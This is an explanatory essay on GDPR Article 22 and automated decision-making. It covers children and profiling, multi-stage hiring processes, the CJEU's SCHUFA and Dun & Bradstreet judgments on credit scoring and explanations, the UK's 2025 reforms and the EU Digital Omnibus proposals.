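Recital 71 states that solely automated decisions with significant effects "should not concern a child". Read literally, this would rule out all such decisions about children, even those authorised by law. In its draft guidance, the Article 29 Working Party saw no absolute prohibition, because Article 22 does not repeat the wording, but it recommended that controllers avoid relying on the three exceptions "wherever possible". It accepted that such decisions about children may sometimes be necessary, "for example to protect their welfare", and required safeguards appropriate for children in those cases.

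The regulators used the recital inconsistently. They set aside its sentence on children because the article lacks it, repeated its explanation safeguard although the article lacks that too, and in the final version cited a third passage to support the general ban. A possible justification is that a recital can extend an ambiguous provision but cannot narrow a clear one, according to legal research that Edwards and Veale cite. The exceptions in Article 22(2) clearly apply to people of any age, so a recital could not exclude children from them, but it could add an explanation to the open list of safeguards in Article 22(3). The regulators did not offer this reasoning, so a controller could only guess how they would treat the rest of the recital.

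In the final version, the Article 29 Working Party replaced "wherever possible" with "as a rule", which seems slightly more lenient. The draft would have left little room for automation, because a controller with enough staff can nearly always have a person decide. A rule can have exceptions for good reasons, but the only reason the regulators named was still the child's welfare.

The final guidance would have given little help to a city that assigns secondary-school places by algorithm. It includes access to education among the effects that may be significant, and a national law might authorise the system. The city could argue that an algorithm treats families more equally than officials would, but the regulators did not say whether fairness or efficiency can justify an exception, or whether only protection from harm can. They also did not say at what age somebody stops counting as a child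 for this purpose, or what safeguards would suit a ten-year-old. The city could avoid these questions by having officials genuinely review each placement, because Article 22 would then not apply.

It can also be hard to tell whether a decision about a child is significant. The Working Party wrote that decisions influencing a child's choices and behaviour could be significant, depending on the choices. According to Edwards and Veale, Mendoza and Bygrave thought an advert might have significant consequences if aimed at a child, despite their doubts about advertising.

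The regulators gave more definite advice on marketing, and it applies whether or not Article 22 does. Organisations should "in general" refrain from profiling children for marketing purposes, because children are more easily influenced and may not understand the motives behind it. Their example was an online game that uses profiling to find the players most likely to spend money. In the final version they added a footnote quoting their stricter 2013 opinion on mobile apps. There they said that controllers should not process children's data for behavioural advertising at all, directly or indirectly, since this goes beyond what a child can understand and therefore beyond lawful processing. A games company could thus read the main text as permitting exceptions that the footnote rules out. The regulators also cited an EU study which found that marketing clearly affects children's behaviour. The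 study covered only children aged 6 to 12, as they noted in the final version, so it offers little guidance on teenagers.

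## How courts and legislators have answered since 2018

The regulators' test for human involvement works best when a machine produces one result and a person then reviews it. But many organisations make decisions in several stages, some automated and some manual. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) used stylised examples of such processes to raise five problems with Article 22.

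### Which step is the decision?

All five problems arise for a hypothetical employer that receives 1,000 applications for one job. Its software rejects 800 and ranks the remaining 200. A recruiter then carefully reads the 20 at the top and hires somebody.

The process includes real human judgement, but the 800 rejected applicants got none. It is also unclear which step is the decision, because the rejection, the ranking and the hiring could each count as one. The software also processed the successful applicant's application and could have rejected it. Article 22 covers all 1,000 applicants if possible effects count, but if only actual effects count, the employer cannot know whom it covers until the software has run. An applicant ranked 150th survived the automated rejection but had no real chance, because the recruiter stopped at 20. Anyone who asks only whether a human made the final choice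 will overlook that the software did most of the selecting.

Hildebrandt (2022), reviewing the article for the legal scholarship website Jotwell, thought this focus on the last step was perhaps the most significant problem. A company may estimate how much someone is willing to pay, and its staff may then use that estimate in decisions about insurance, housing or credit. Such decisions escape Article 22 because a human makes them, even if the estimate largely determines the result. Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find clear, fair and consistent interpretations in many realistic cases.

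Four Uber drivers went to court in the Netherlands to challenge the deactivation of their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in three of the four cases that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The court's approach is close to the regulators' test, which Edwards and Veale had described as untested. The court also put the burden of proof on Uber, which matters because drivers cannot see what the company's reviewers do.

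### A credit score as a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, dealt with the problem of identifying where in a process the decision is made. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her access to her data and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score itself was an automated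 decision.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court read "decision" broadly because Recital 71 says a decision "may include a measure". It treated the score as solely automated because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. It found the effect significant because, according to the German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

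The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its scoring to OQ under Article 15, and the bank generally could not explain it because it would not know how the scoring worked. The regulators' loan example had expected the lender to explain a score even if an agency had calculated it. The Court's solution is more realistic because it places the duty on the company that knows how the score works.

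The judgment settled the dispute over whether Article 22(1) is a ban or a right to object. The CJEU held that it lays down "a prohibition in principle", which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Regulators had read it the same way, although the Court did not cite their guidance. The Court briefly explained its reading by taking the exceptions together with Recital 71, as the regulators had, and did not discuss the objections based on the article's wording and drafting history. Critics can still find this reading unconvincing, but companies in the EU can no longer rely on the view that Article 22(1) is only a right to object.

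The Court also gave Recital 71 more force on bias by holding that a national law authorising automated decisions must require controllers to use appropriate statistical procedures, reduce errors and prevent discriminatory effects. This supports the bias checks in the regulators' guidance, at least for decisions that a law authorises. Such a law must also let people obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the decision. The Court did not mention an explanation of the decision, which Recital 71 lists alongside these rights.

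SCHUFA itself needed one of the three exceptions to the ban. The Wiesbaden court saw only one possible exception, in a section of Germany's data protection law, and doubted that it was sufficient because the section regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the CJEU left the German judges to decide whether the score had in fact played a determining role in OQ's refusal, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA met its conditions.

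The weak point of the ruling is the phrase "draws strongly". It clearly covers banks that refuse nearly everyone with a low score, but the Court gave no threshold for deciding whether it also covers a bank that refuses, say, 60 percent of such applicants. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank and only as information at another, so the agency's duties depend on how its customers use the score, which it may not know.

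The ruling also helps less with a process that one organisation runs from start to finish. The hypothetical employer holds all the information about its own software, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise. The ranking may still count as a decision, since the recruiter relies on it to choose which applications to read. But the Court did not have to say how much a human must contribute, because no human took part in the stage it treated as the decision.

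### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU turned to explanations of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her any more.

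In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but this did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new.

CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert. The expert thought that the agency should disclose at least the data it had used, its formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought it should provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. There was good reason to check, because the information the agency had given CK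 suggested that her credit was very good.

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It reasoned mainly that the purpose of the information is to help people use their rights under Article 22(3) to give their view and contest the decision, which they cannot fully do without understanding the reasons for it. The Court also relied on Recital 71, which refers to an explanation.

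This ruling contradicts both the regulators and Wachter and colleagues. It is closer to the view of Edwards and Veale, who had looked to Article 15 for a right to an explanation. But they had distrusted Recital 71, and the Court was willing to rely on it once it could base the right on a binding article.

The Court cited with approval the 2018 guidance on the form of the explanation, in which regulators told controllers to find simple ways to convey the reasons for a decision or the criteria behind it. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because people could not readily understand either. The controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that people can tell which of their data it used, even if the system is complex.

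The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This resembles the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed. Several changes might have earned CK the contract, and the Court did not say which the agency would have to mention, so the agency is left with the choice that worried Bordt and colleagues.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list either. CK can obtain the credit profile behind the refusal, and the agency must explain why that profile differed from the favourable result it had shown her. But she has no automatic right to see other people's scores to test the explanation. If a controller believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

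An Austrian law that generally refused access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The Court's rule allows some trade secrets to be withheld, so it is less absolute than the regulators' 2018 position, but it is more practical because the company no longer decides whether its own secrecy claim is valid.

CK's case supports Edwards and Veale's warning about the transparency fallacy. The CJEU ruled more than five years after she had won an enforceable judgment, and the Vienna court still had to apply its answer. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a phone contract. The ruling also concerns only decisions that fall under Article 22, and the Court did not address whether Article 15 extends to partly automated ones.

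### The UK gives up the general ban

The UK kept the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) as domestic law when it left the EU. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of that domestic version with Articles 22A to 22D.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". This puts the regulators' idea into the statute but leaves "meaningful" undefined. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision. Under Article 22D, ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations stating which kinds of case do or do not involve a human meaningfully, and which decisions do or do not have similarly significant effects. These regulations could settle hard cases faster than litigation, but a government could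 also use them to take a controversial system outside the rules.

The general restriction still applies only where a significant decision is based at least partly on special category data. The controller then needs either the person's explicit consent, or both reasons of substantial public interest and a contract or law that makes the decision necessary or authorises it. Article 22B also forbids solely automated decisions that rely on the new legal ground for a list of recognised legitimate interests.

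For other data, controllers may automate significant decisions if they have an ordinary legal ground and provide safeguards. A British online lender can therefore try to rely on its legitimate interests to let an algorithm refuse applicants, a ground that Article 22 does not allow in the EU. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This is close to what Jisc wanted in 2017, which was review after the decision instead of a ban. The list of safeguards does not mention an explanation, and British courts may consider the CJEU's 2025 judgment but need not follow it.

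The reform makes the unresolved question of whether inferred data counts as special category data more important. In 2018 the answer affected which exceptions a controller could use, but in the UK it can now determine whether the controller needs an exception at all. If a lender's model contains a composite variable that happens to correlate with religion, the decision may rely partly on special category data, and the restriction would apply. If such a variable does not count as special category data, the lender can proceed without consent.

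The UK's Information Commissioner's Office published its draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* for consultation on 31 March 2026. It covers what counts as a solely automated decision, when controllers can rely on legitimate interests, and what they must tell people. The regulator plans to use the guidance in preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

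### The EU considers rewording Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, concluded that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also saw a shift away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions".

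The change Turki describes concerns the contract exception. At present, a company's claim that it needs to automate a decision can be weakened if a person could make the decision equally effectively. Under the proposal, that possibility would no longer be enough by itself to defeat the claim. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec, in a study for the European Trade Union Institute, applied the proposed amendments to four earlier workplace disputes. They concluded that Uber would have had a stronger position, because it could have argued that its contracts with drivers required automated fraud detection even if a person could have decided.

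The regulators had accepted that automation might be necessary for an employer with too many applications to read. The proposal would also help companies that don't have this problem. Even if Article 22 remained a ban, the contract exception could then allow much of what the ban was meant to stop.

Another amendment could weaken the right to an explanation by giving controllers more room to resist access requests that serve purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. Contesting an automated decision is itself a right under the GDPR, but a dismissed driver may want the same information both to contest the decision and to pursue an employment dispute, and the company could insist that the dispute was the real purpose of the request.

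The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in a joint opinion of February 2026. According to the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting*, they rejected defining abuse by a request's purpose. They also asked for clarification of the Article 22 amendments to make them "meaningful and legally sound".

The member states showed less enthusiasm for changing Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that their governments' early compromise text in the Council appeared to have dropped the change. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports the main points, including the definition of personal data and the training of AI, and mentions no change to Article 22. The European Parliament was still discussing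 the package in mid-November, and negotiations between the institutions cannot start until it has a position, so Article 22 keeps its original wording for now.

Other EU laws also address some of the paper's subjects. The Digital Services Act of 2022 bans online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors, and from showing anyone adverts based on profiling that uses special category data. The AI Act of 2024 gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in certain significant decisions about them, even if a human made the final decision. However, Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports an agreement to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, which will probably also delay the practical use of this right. The Council adopted the amendments in June 2026, according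 to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

In 2025 the CJEU still cited the Working Party's February 2018 guidance on automated decisions, but part of that guidance conflicts with the court's judgment. A lender that followed the Working Party's reading of Article 15 and sent every refused applicant the same general description would probably break the law. The EDPB plans joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact.
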